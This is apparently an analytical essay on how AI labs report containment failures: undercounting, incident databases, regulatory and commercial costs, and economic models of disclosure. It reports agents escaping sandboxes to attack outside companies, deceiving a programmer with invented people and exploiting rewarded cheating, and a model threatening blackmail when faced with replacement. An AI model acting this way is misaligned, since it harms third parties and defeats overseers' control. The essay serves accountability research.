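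Even a perfect test of this kind would compare models, not labs. A lab's safety also depends on its sandboxes, its monitors and the staff who read the alerts, all of which AISI replaced with its own. But the evidence about why Mythos 5 attacked is now stronger than Lemieux and Abouzeid's rating suggests. AISI and Anthropic studied different incidents, and both found the model reasoning towards a convenient conclusion. They shared findings as they worked, so their results aren't fully independent. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

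### The dark figure

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that never reach official statistics. Applied to AI agents, it covers incidents that nobody detected and incidents that somebody detected but never reported. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that the dark figure is a structural feature of the record, because the company that runs an agent also holds the logs, chooses the labels and decides when to speak.

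They support this with cases in which a second review found more than the first, such as Anthropic's missed break-in and Transluce's discovery of activity before May. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company later recovered by retracing how the attacker had encoded them. OpenAI has said reviewing its agents' logs will take months and that it has been notifying dozens of third parties. Those notices are private, so outsiders can't tell how many concern cases that are already public.

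These examples show that the early counts were too low, but not by how much. A lab could estimate the shortfall by running two independent searches and checking how many of the incidents found by one the other missed. Anthropic's two searches weren't fully independent and could have missed the same incidents, because the staff who designed the second were familiar with the known incidents and both searches relied on AI to read the transcripts. A cleaner test would be to plant artificial incidents in the logs and count how many the search finds.

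Lemieux and Abouzeid want a reporting system to count contained cases as well as failures. This would help with the problem of unreported incidents. It would also let readers compare sandboxes that stopped an agent from getting out with those that failed, and learn which controls work.

### How an incident reaches a public database

Many people will learn about these events from a database, after further filtering. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database has an entry on AISI's test that links to AISI's own post and to coverage by Reuters, the *Washington Post* and others. Before an event gets an entry, someone has to notice it and make it public, journalists usually have to consider it a story, and an editor has to decide that it meets the database's definition of an incident.

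Each step favours some events over others. Mengesha and colleagues find that databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events covered in English and too few slow or diffuse ones. An agent that invents people to deceive a programmer makes a good headline, but the Mythos 5 runs that merely exposed attack tools to the internet probably wouldn't have attracted news coverage on their own.

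Reporting delays also distort the record. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. This year's containment failures were spread from January to July, but when sorted by publication date they look like an outbreak that began in mid-July. Trends can still be informative when reporting habits stay the same, but these habits changed abruptly once OpenAI had named its own models and other labs began to search.

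An incident count also depends on what is treated as one incident. A database could count AISI's test as one incident, as 10 (one per run) or as 19 (one per action), and the attack on Hugging Face as one or as about 700 (one per agent). Mengesha and colleagues used an incident database to count conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Three of the 2025 entries, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, each summarised many cases. Such entries probably account for most of the apparent increase.

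Self-driving cars are the exception. California requires every company testing them on public roads to report collisions, and it also records the miles they drive, so researchers can calculate a rate of collisions per mile. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check what could be learned about the same cars from the news-based database. They concluded that statistical corrections alone can't turn such a database into a measure of risk, and that experts who know the technology have to interpret the numbers. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a mile is a run, and labs seldom publish how many runs they carry out.

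### What a useful account contains

Each of these limits points to something that a lab could put in its account. Ezell and colleagues drew up a list of their own in 2025, before any of these incidents, by asking what an investigator would need to find the cause of a single one. The two lists overlap only in part:

| What the account should give | What readers could then work out | On Ezell and colleagues' list? |
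|---|---|---|
| The number of runs in which it could have happened, and what the lab counts as one incident | A rate | No |
| The share of runs the lab checks, and how many known cases its checks find | How many incidents it has probably missed | No |
| The lab's rule for publishing, and the number of lesser cases it left out | Whether silence means that nothing happened | No |
| The conditions: instructions, tools, internet access, missing safeguards | Where else the behaviour might occur | Yes |
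| The exact model, version and settings | Whether others can reproduce the behaviour | Yes |
| A dated timeline with the first warning, who saw it and what they decided | Which signs to look for, and where the response broke down | Only the timestamps |
| The controls that held as well as those that failed | Which controls are worth copying | Partly, through logs of filters |
| The facts kept apart from the explanation, with excerpts of the agent's reasoning | Whether the explanation holds up | The excerpts, in redacted form |

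The 2025 list by Ezell and colleagues omits the first three rows because an investigator explaining one incident doesn't need a denominator. Its omission of staff decisions is more serious. The list sorts causes into the system's design, the context it works in and the agent's errors. OpenAI could have reported every item on it for the Hugging Face break-in without mentioning that its on-call staff had found the agents' message board two weeks earlier and let the run continue.

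Their list is better on the technical side. It includes each tool's documentation, how the agent got access to the tool, and a log of recent changes to the model and its surrounding software. They also distinguish what belongs in a report from what a developer should keep for investigators, such as complete logs, training records and the means to rerun the model. AISI's follow-up depended on this kind of material. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic worked from the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted versions.

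A lab can investigate an incident only if it has kept the logs. Ezell and colleagues found that many developers keep records only briefly, and that Anthropic's default for its customers' data was 30 days. If Anthropic had deleted its own test transcripts after 30 days, it could not have discovered in August the break-in that happened in January. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board when it rebuilt its package server.

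Transcripts can expose personal data or working attack methods, so a lab has good reason to restrict them, but the details most often missing carry much less risk. OpenAI allowed the number of agents in its hacking test to be given only as "tens of thousands", so the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face could be anything from 0.7% to 3.5% of the total. A figure rounded to the nearest ten thousand would have narrowed that range considerably without helping anyone repeat the attack.

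## What does it cost a lab to publish?

A lab that publishes an account of a containment failure may later face subpoenas, lawsuits and worried customers, but it might have faced them anyway because its agents had broken into someone else's systems. To work out how much harm publication itself does to the lab, we need to separate three kinds of loss.

The cost of the incident is what the lab would lose even if only the people directly involved ever heard about it. It includes repairs, compensation for victims and halted research. The cost of disclosure is any further loss from telling the public. The cost of concealment arises when someone else reveals an incident the lab already knew about, and people blame the lab for its silence as well as for the incident.

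How much a lab loses by disclosing an incident is the hardest thing to measure, because we never see what would have happened if the lab had kept it quiet. Disclosure can even leave the lab better off than silence would. If the facts were going to come out anyway, a lab that publishes first may lose less than one that waits.

The Hugging Face case shows how hard it is to separate the cost of publishing from the cost of the incident itself. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were involved, and members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July. Anyone who lost trust in OpenAI that week had learned about its role and its decision to publish from the same post. OpenAI also could not have counted on secrecy, because Hugging Face had already informed law enforcement and was exchanging information with OpenAI by 20 July.

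Some costs would be hard to classify as costs of the incident or of publishing it, even with access to a lab's records. In August OpenAI announced that it would slow the development of its most advanced models to ensure their safety, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. This looks like a cost of the incident, because a careful lab would have slowed down without any publicity. But public attention may have prolonged the slowdown, and only OpenAI could say by how much.

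### Investigations, lawsuits and bills

The official reactions are the best evidence, because officials usually give reasons and their actions have dates. The last column of the table is a judgement based on both.

| Action | Date (2026) | What most likely set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Reportedly before 21 July | Unknown, but not OpenAI's disclosure |
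| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | The break-in, once OpenAI had named its models |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Neither; a draft existed in June |
| Senator Hawley's investigation | By 10 September | OpenAI's account of how it handled the warnings |
| California's investigation and subpoena | September | The break-in |
| Australian prime minister's complaint | September | The intrusion and the delay in reporting it |
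| Florida's request for an injunction | 28 September | Alleged safety failings, with a press report on undisclosed incidents as support |
| Lawsuit by a public interest law group | 29 September | The break-in |
| Lawsuits by eight states | Mid-October | Mainly child safety |

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the investigation began before OpenAI's post of 21 July. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, say it began "earlier this year", and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says it began this summer. All three would be right if the agency started in June or the first weeks of July. The FTC hasn't explained publicly what prompted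 the investigation, but OpenAI's disclosure did not prompt it if Walker's dating is correct.

The disclosures may still have made the investigation more burdensome, because investigators can use a public account to work out which records to ask for. In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

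A rival would be hasty to conclude that the FTC targets labs for being candid, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are also the two labs that have published most about their containment failures. OpenAI had the most serious incident, and both companies would be obvious targets for any inquiry into AI. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when their cybersecurity tests lead to hacks. Such a rule would apply to a lab whether or not it had published anything.

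According to Capelouto and Gold, the FTC is also investigating METR, which took part in the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. If reviewers have to pay lawyers, some may be less willing to examine a lab's records.

Senator Josh Hawley's investigation is the clearest case of a negative consequence of disclosure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was acting in response to OpenAI's own published investigation. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not done more once its researchers knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI had revealed that failure itself in its August report, which described the warnings of May, June and July. The short post of 21 July had contained nothing comparable.

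Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details, and he demanded a wide range of documents and answers to 16 questions. A lab's lawyers could conclude from his letter that labs should publish less, because the details OpenAI disclosed gave him his main charge, or that they should publish more, because the redactions gave him another charge and a reason to demand more information. He cited recent public warnings by AI researchers about human extinction, so he might have opened an investigation that month even if OpenAI had published a blander report.

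The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the break-in in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta argued that developers have a legal duty to make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. His statement did not criticise the timing or content of OpenAI's accounts of the break-in.

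OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri defended the company by telling CBS News that it had notified affected organisations and published its findings, according to *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It is too early to tell whether Attorney General Bonta's office will give the company any credit for this.

The Florida case comes closer to showing that concealment can harm a lab. On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of them previously undisclosed. Two days later, Walker writes, Florida's attorney general cited that report when he asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Many of the incidents may turn out to be trivial, but the court learned of them from OpenAI's opponent before OpenAI could explain which ones mattered.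 The silence strengthened Florida's case but probably didn't create it, since the state's main complaint was about inadequate safety measures.

The largest group of lawsuits has the weakest connection to disclosure. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of exposing children to harmful content and misleading users about safety. They also cite the agent incidents, and one complaint calls the models "cyberhacking agents". Iowa and Nebraska both mention the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa had already led a coalition of 15 states seeking information about the break-in, according to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The states would probably have sued over child safety anyway, but the incidents gave them more to ask for. Arkansas, for example, wants a court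 to halt the testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards.

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act appeared on the same day, but the timing alone doesn't show that both were consequences of OpenAI's post. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had already released a discussion draft in June, according to Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

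Of these cases, the Australian one best distinguishes the reputational harm of disclosing an incident from the harm of disclosing it late. The prime minister complained in particular about how long OpenAI had taken to report the Medicare intrusion. Earlier notice would have spared OpenAI that complaint, though not the embarrassment of the intrusion.

So far these actions have brought the labs legal fees, demands on executives' time and uncertainty. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that at the beginning of October the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violation. Under most of the legal theories described here, any fines or court orders would punish the break-in or misleading claims about safety. None of the theories would punish a lab simply for publishing an account, but publishing is an indirect risk because the account supplies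 the evidence.

### Revenue, customers and valuation

Anthropic has the most reliable commercial figures because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In the third quarter, when it disclosed all four of its break-ins, revenue was about $16.96 billion. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

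The same figures imply that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the quarter of the disclosures, so they don't rule out harm. Revenue rose by more than 140% from the first quarter to the second, from roughly $4.7 billion to $11.5 billion. It then rose by about $5.4 billion in the third, compared with $6.8 billion in the second.

We can't tell from either the growth or the slowdown what disclosure cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data, and strong competition from OpenAI. He doesn't mention the break-ins. His explanation is plausible, but he had no data on why particular customers spent less.

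A moderate loss would also be very hard to detect at this rate of growth. If the disclosures had cost Anthropic 3% of its third-quarter revenue, or about half a billion dollars, the quarter's growth would have fallen only from about 52% to 47%. No outsider could separate that effect from a price change, a rival's new model or a slow August.

There is even less evidence about individual customers. Anthropic's prospectus showed that more than 1,900 customers had each paid at least $1 million over the previous year. According to Asianet Newsable, that was nearly double the number in April. The figure makes a mass departure of large customers unlikely. But it covers payments over 12 months, so it could still include a company that left in August, and it doesn't measure how many others decided not to sign up.

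OpenAI's figures are less reliable because it is still a private company. In October a source told Reuters that OpenAI had reported annualised revenue of $50 billion to investors and expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But in late September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. The two reports may define revenue differently, or one may be wrong.

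According to the Reuters source, OpenAI credited its faster growth to GPT-6 Astra, the model it began to release on 3 September. It had also cut the prices of cheaper models, which it said had increased their use. OpenAI was trying to raise money, so it had a strong incentive to emphasise good news. Even if the figures are accurate, a new flagship model and lower prices could easily hide the loss of customers worried about security.

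Investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value twice, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November. The Paypers links the first cut to a company briefing on its finances and the second to a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17% higher on the first day. At least some investors were willing to buy after four disclosed break-ins, but we can't tell whether they would have paid more without them.

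The prospectus treats safety incidents as a financial risk to Anthropic, even when they happen at other companies. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports its warning that a serious incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If that is right, an incident at one company can also harm its competitors. But a company that sells shares has to list possible risks, and investors can sue if it leaves one out, so the warning is weak evidence that such incidents have already harmed Anthropic.

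Another warning in the prospectus relates more directly to the consequences of speaking out. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government contracts, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that relays Politico's coverage. This warning concerns political statements, and a plain account of a break-in might not provoke the same response. But an administration that already disliked a lab could use it as grounds for an investigation.

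Opinion polls are little help in measuring how a disclosure affects a lab's reputation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, which found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. That figure doesn't show whether people trust OpenAI less than they did in June, or less than they trust Google. To measure that, pollsters would need to ask about each lab by name before and after a disclosure, and check whether respondents had heard of the incident.

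### Share prices after data breaches

Researchers have studied a related question for more than 20 years, which is what happens to a company's share price when it announces a data breach. They use a method called an event study. For each company, they first estimate how its shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return is the difference between what the shares did after the announcement and what they would normally have done:

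abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the company's usual return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly its shares follow the market. Suppose the market falls by 1.5% on the day of an announcement, and the shares of a company with an α of zero and a β of 1.2 fall by 3%. The expected return was −1.8%, so the abnormal return is −1.2%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days and average them across many companies, because one company's shares move for too many reasons unrelated to the announcement.

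The average loss in market value after a breach announcement is usually small. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that breached companies lost about 2.1% of their value within two days. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found a loss of about 0.6% on the day of the announcement, which grew the next day and then faded until it was no longer statistically significant. *The Impact of Information Security Events to the Stock Market* (Spanos and Angelis, 2016) reviewed 45 studies and found that about three-quarters reported a statistically significant effect. That review is a decade old, and investors may have become more used to breaches since.

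Most of these studies can't separate the cost of a breach from the cost of announcing it, because investors learn about both at once. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) came closer by comparing attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and by about 3.6% if the company had withheld it.

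The gap is large, but some of it must reflect worse breaches rather than a penalty for silence, because companies tended to withhold the more serious attacks. The result still counts against the idea that companies lose little when concealment fails. It can't show how much they gained from attacks they concealed successfully, because the study couldn't include them.

These findings apply only loosely to AI labs. The companies in the breach studies were attacked, whereas in the 2026 incidents the attack came from the lab. Hugging Face is more like the breached companies, but it had no share price before Nvidia agreed in September to buy it for $12.93 billion. Data breaches also expose a company's own customers, and OpenAI's agents did not expose OpenAI's. Investors may also see a break-in by an AI model partly as proof that the model is powerful, while a retailer's loss of credit card numbers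 has no similar effect.

Of the four labs that acknowledged break-ins in 2026, only Google and Meta had publicly traded shares before November, and both have businesses so large that one model's test would hardly affect their share prices. Anthropic's next disclosure will be its first as a publicly traded company, but a single case won't settle much. On the first day of trading, its shares fell more than 15%, from a high of $115 to a close of $97.17. An effect of 1% or 2% could easily disappear in movements of that size.

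### Does it help to admit a failure first?

Psychologists have studied this question with experiments, which can hold the failure constant and change only who reveals it. They call revealing one's own bad news "stealing thunder", and they first studied it with mock jurors. In *Stealing Thunder*, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) applied the idea to organisations in a crisis. Participants rated an organisation as more credible when it broke the news itself than when another party did, and those who found it more credible tended to see the crisis as less severe.

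The design solves the problem that makes the events of 2026 so hard to interpret. Everyone in such an experiment reads about the same failure, so any difference in their ratings must come from how they learned about it. However, the experiment compares disclosure with exposure by someone else, not with successful secrecy. It therefore supports the view that a lab should disclose a failure first if the facts are coming out anyway, but it doesn't show that a lab benefits from revealing a failure nobody else would have found.

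The benefit can also disappear if people suspect a tactic. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, found that stealing thunder stopped working on mock jurors when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to them. Some opponents of AI labs make a similar argument. Walker reports that Ferguson accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Ferguson was talking about the industry's warnings in general, but a reader who agrees with him may regard a frank incident report as another such attempt.

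There are other reasons for caution. Participants in these experiments usually read one short story about an organisation in which they have no stake and judge it immediately, whereas a bank that uses Claude has contracts, its own security staff and months to think. Prosecutors may appreciate a company's honesty and still use what it admits. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made repeated disclosures, and people who were impressed by the first may be less forgiving of later ones.

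Only some of the disclosures fit the experimental model. Anthropic broke its own news on 30 July, when none of the victims it reached had noticed anything. OpenAI was the first to name its models on 21 July, but the victim had already announced the break-in. OpenAI also lost the chance to disclose the German wiki incident first, because outsiders published before it did. If the experiments apply, Anthropic should have gained the most credit in July, but no before-and-after survey has tested that.

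### Praise, criticism and the word "rogue"

OpenAI received some credit for its post of 21 July. Common Dreams reported that some observers had praised the company's frankness. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and argued that AI safety would be solved in the open, not by companies working in secret. His thanks are notable because his company had been attacked, but he also had a business relationship with OpenAI to protect.

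A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) advised businesses to reward suppliers that disclose near misses, and argued that hiding the incident would have damaged trust once it came out. If enough customers followed that advice, publishing could win a lab revenue as well as lose it. The commentary offers no evidence that customers do this, and those who want to reward candour would need to know which of the silent suppliers had something to disclose.

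David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, didn't join in the praise. "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," he said, adding that he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk. His objection has merit, because an honest account doesn't undo a break-in. A lab that earned praise for every disclosure might also feel less pressure to prevent the next incident. But people can hold a lab fully responsible for a break-in without penalizing it further for describing what happened. Krueger's remark only denies the lab credit for its disclosure and doesn't call for an added penalty.

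Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the incident with terms such as "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argued that they prevent people from distinguishing real autonomy from a badly designed reward in a task the AI was told to do. OpenAI later found that it had rewarded cheating during training, which supports part of her argument because it is the kind of ordinary engineering fault she had in mind. But she also said the model had been "given access" to do its task, although the agents broke out of a sandbox meant to keep them off the open internet.

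Her complaint matters here because a lab controls its own report but not how other people describe it. The press and several state lawsuits have described the agents as rogue. Anthropic's models had attacked real companies partly because someone had left a connection open, and a reader who sees only "rogue AI" in a headline won't know that. Labs that expect careful accounts to end up as alarming headlines have a reason to write shorter accounts. But shorter accounts give reporters less to go on, which makes the headlines harder to correct.

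An earlier case shows the effect of disclosure alone more clearly. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page safety report. In one test, researchers placed the model in a fictional company and let it read emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair. In another test, the model reported its users to the authorities for apparent wrongdoing.

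Sharon Goldman described the reaction in a Fortune column that Today Headline republished. Headlines announced that the model would scheme and resort to blackmail, and critics on social media said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. The test had no real victim, and outsiders would probably never have heard of it without the report. Disclosure therefore caused almost all of the backlash, which isn't true of any of the 2026 break-ins.

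Goldman worried that other companies would see the backlash to Opus 4 and publish less. She pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and that Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Both happened before the backlash, so labs already had other reasons to publish little.

She also quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert, who said that only a small minority of people need such details. That helps explain why publishing can be useful and still bring a lab little reward. Most potential customers see only the word "blackmail", not the 120 pages from which specialists learn how the test worked.

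The backlash doesn't seem to have done Anthropic lasting commercial harm. Goldman called it a $60 billion company, and it went public 18 months later at around $1.5 trillion, though its value might have grown just as fast without the controversy. The backlash also didn't stop the company from publishing. In July 2026, it voluntarily disclosed its first three break-ins.

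## Why would a lab publish, and when would it stay silent?

In July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that its victims had not noticed, while Google kept quiet about three similar ones for about seven weeks. Economists have studied choices like these since around 1980, usually in the case of a seller who knows more about a product than its buyers. The seller's gain from silence depends on what buyers will assume if they hear nothing.

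### How silence becomes bad news

The basic argument comes from two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. To apply it to labs, suppose each lab has a safety record between 0 (worst) and 100 (best), with records spread evenly over that range. Each lab knows its own record and can prove it at no cost. It can stay silent but can't lie, and it wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible.

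Suppose labs' containment records are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). If every lab stayed silent, outsiders would assume each had the average record of 50, so labs above 50 would gain by publishing. Outsiders would then know that the silent labs were below 50 and put them at 25 on average, so labs between 25 and 50 would want to publish too. The same reasoning applies at 12.5 and so on, until only the worst lab has nothing to gain. Every other lab publishes to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, even if nobody cares about openness.

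In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye observed that most theories until then had reached this conclusion wherever companies could make believable announcements. He was trying to explain why real managers are more selective about what they disclose. Since they are, at least one of the assumptions above must be wrong.

### When outsiders can't tell what a lab knows

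In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) considered facts whose disclosure would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. Managers can withhold such facts because investors don't know whether the managers have them. Investors can't distinguish a company that is withholding something from one that has nothing to report.

Suppose a lab holds evidence of its own record with probability q. A lab without evidence has nothing to publish and can't prove that it has nothing. A lab with evidence publishes if its record is above some threshold t. The silent labs are then a mixture:

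- Labs without evidence make up a share 1 − q of all labs, and their average record is 50.
- Labs that are hiding a bad record make up a share q × t/100, and their average record is t/2.

Outsiders can't tell them apart, so they judge every silent lab by the weighted average:

estimate = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × t/100]

A lab whose record is exactly t must do equally well either way. If it publishes, outsiders rate it at t, and if it stays silent, they rate it at the estimate, so the two must be equal. Setting them equal and writing s for t/100 gives a quadratic equation:

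q × s² + 2(1 − q) × s − (1 − q) = 0

Its positive solution is the threshold:

t = 100 × (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) ÷ q

When q is 0.5, the threshold is about 41. When q is 0.9, it falls to about 24. The same equations show how many labs are silent and how many of those are hiding something:

| Chance that a lab holds evidence (q) | Labs with evidence stay silent below | Silent labs, as a share of all labs | Share of silent labs hiding a bad record |
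|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

A lab with a record of 30 can stay silent when q is 0.5, because outsiders will assume its record is 41. When q is 0.9, they would assume 24, so the lab does better to publish. Better monitoring therefore makes it harder to stay silent, but only if outsiders know about it. If the lab improved its monitoring in secret, outsiders would still assume 41 and the lab could keep hiding its 30. OpenAI's public claim that its current monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack a day early also made it harder for the company to plead ignorance next time.

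But as monitoring improves, concealment first rises and then falls. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all labs that are hiding a bad record, which is 21% when q is 0.5, 25% when it is 0.75 and 22% when it is 0.9. Labs with better monitoring discover more failures, so more of them have something to hide. Concealment becomes rare only when nearly every lab knows its own record and outsiders know this.

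### When publishing has a price

Robert Verrecchia offered a different explanation in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). In his model, everyone knows that every company has the information, but publishing it harms the company, for example because competitors can use it. Suppose a lab loses 10 points by publishing. A lab at the threshold t gets t − 10 if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't. These are equal when t is 20, so labs below 20 stay silent. Outsiders know that every silent lab is below 20, but they can't tell a 2 from a 19.

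Both explanations apply to AI labs. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it withheld the number of agents in its test, which is close to Verrecchia's case. The subpoenas that followed this summer's accounts are another possible harm from publishing. Dye's case better fits the months before July, when few outsiders knew whether labs were searching their logs for break-ins. Better monitoring does little to get a lab to publish more if it is staying silent because publishing would harm it.

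### Did labs publish when silence stopped working?

If these theories are right, a lab should be more willing to publish once a victim knows what happened, because the lab can no longer pretend to have no evidence. It should also be more willing after a rival has published. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, give two examples from other industries. When Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, other banks made similar announcements, and when the waste company Chambers Development wrote off some of its costs, its competitors did the same. One company's announcement suggests that similar companies hold similar information, which raises q for all of them in the equations above.

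| Case | Did the victim know first? | Had a rival lab published? | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Yes, and it had told the public | No | Published a day after identifying its models |
| Anthropic: first three | No; Anthropic told the two it could reach | Yes | Published within a week |
| OpenAI: test built by Irregular | Unknown | Yes | Published |
| Anthropic: fourth | Unknown | Yes | Published the following month |
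| Meta | Unknown | Yes | Confirmed a press report |
| Google | Yes, from Google | Yes | Waited until a newspaper asked |
| OpenAI: German wiki | It saw the edits but was not told the source | Yes, by late July | Waited until outsiders published |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Yes, from OpenAI | Yes | The government announced it |

The Hugging Face case fits the prediction about victims, but the Google and Medicare cases do not, because in both the victim knew and the lab still published nothing. The difference may be that Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident publicly. A company that has suffered a break-in often prefers silence too, since its customers might leave, so telling a victim privately may not make publication more likely.

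The evidence that a rival's disclosure prompts a lab to publish is also mixed. Anthropic began searching after OpenAI's post, and OpenAI disclosed its own Irregular case five days after Anthropic published. But Meta and Google, which had been through the same faulty test environment and seen the same posts, both waited for the press. A rival's disclosure is therefore not enough by itself to make a lab publish.

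The labs' positions in the stock market may also explain their choices. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale in June, and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* gives 22 May for OpenAI's filing. By July both companies had reason to expect that they would eventually have to tell investors about any serious break-in, so they had less to lose by publishing early. Meta and Google were already listed, and their revenues were large enough to make one break-in look trivial. This explanation fits all four labs, but four is a small number, and the companies differ in many other ways.

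Anthropic's July disclosure may fit this framework, under which a lab should hide its worst news. After OpenAI's post, outsiders might have imagined something much worse at Anthropic than six bad runs out of 141,006. If so, Anthropic's record was above the threshold, and publishing it made the company look better than silence would have. The fourth case was less flattering, but Anthropic found it while preparing transcripts for METR, and it would have been risky to hide it from reviewers who were about to see the records.

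The table includes only cases that became public. Because it leaves out any break-in that a lab has kept secret, nobody can use it to estimate how often a lab in a given position publishes.

### Victims, leaks and labs that don't look

In both theories a silent lab can stay silent for as long as it likes. Real containment failures have victims who may sue, staff who may talk and traces that researchers may find. Suppose someone else will expose a hidden record with probability p, and outsiders then mark the lab down by a further F points for having concealed it. A lab with record x should publish if:

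x > estimate − p × F ÷ (1 − p)

If a hidden failure is as likely as not to be exposed, and the penalty for hiding it is 10 points, a lab should publish anything down to 10 points below outsiders' estimate of a silent lab. Such a penalty is plausible, since Amir, Levi and Livne found that share prices fell more after cyberattacks that companies had withheld than after those they had disclosed.

Companies do announce some things because they expect them to leak, at least when the stakes are low. When OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a share sale, it wrote, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it", according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. It didn't do the same with the German wiki, perhaps because its leaders underestimated the chance of exposure.

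The threat of a lawsuit gives a lab reasons both to publish and to stay silent. A victim who might sue makes exposure more likely, which favours publishing early. But the victim's lawyers will read whatever the lab publishes, and a frank account of ignored warnings helps their case. A lab may therefore publish quickly but leave out who knew what. The simple theories don't account for this because they treat disclosure as all or nothing.

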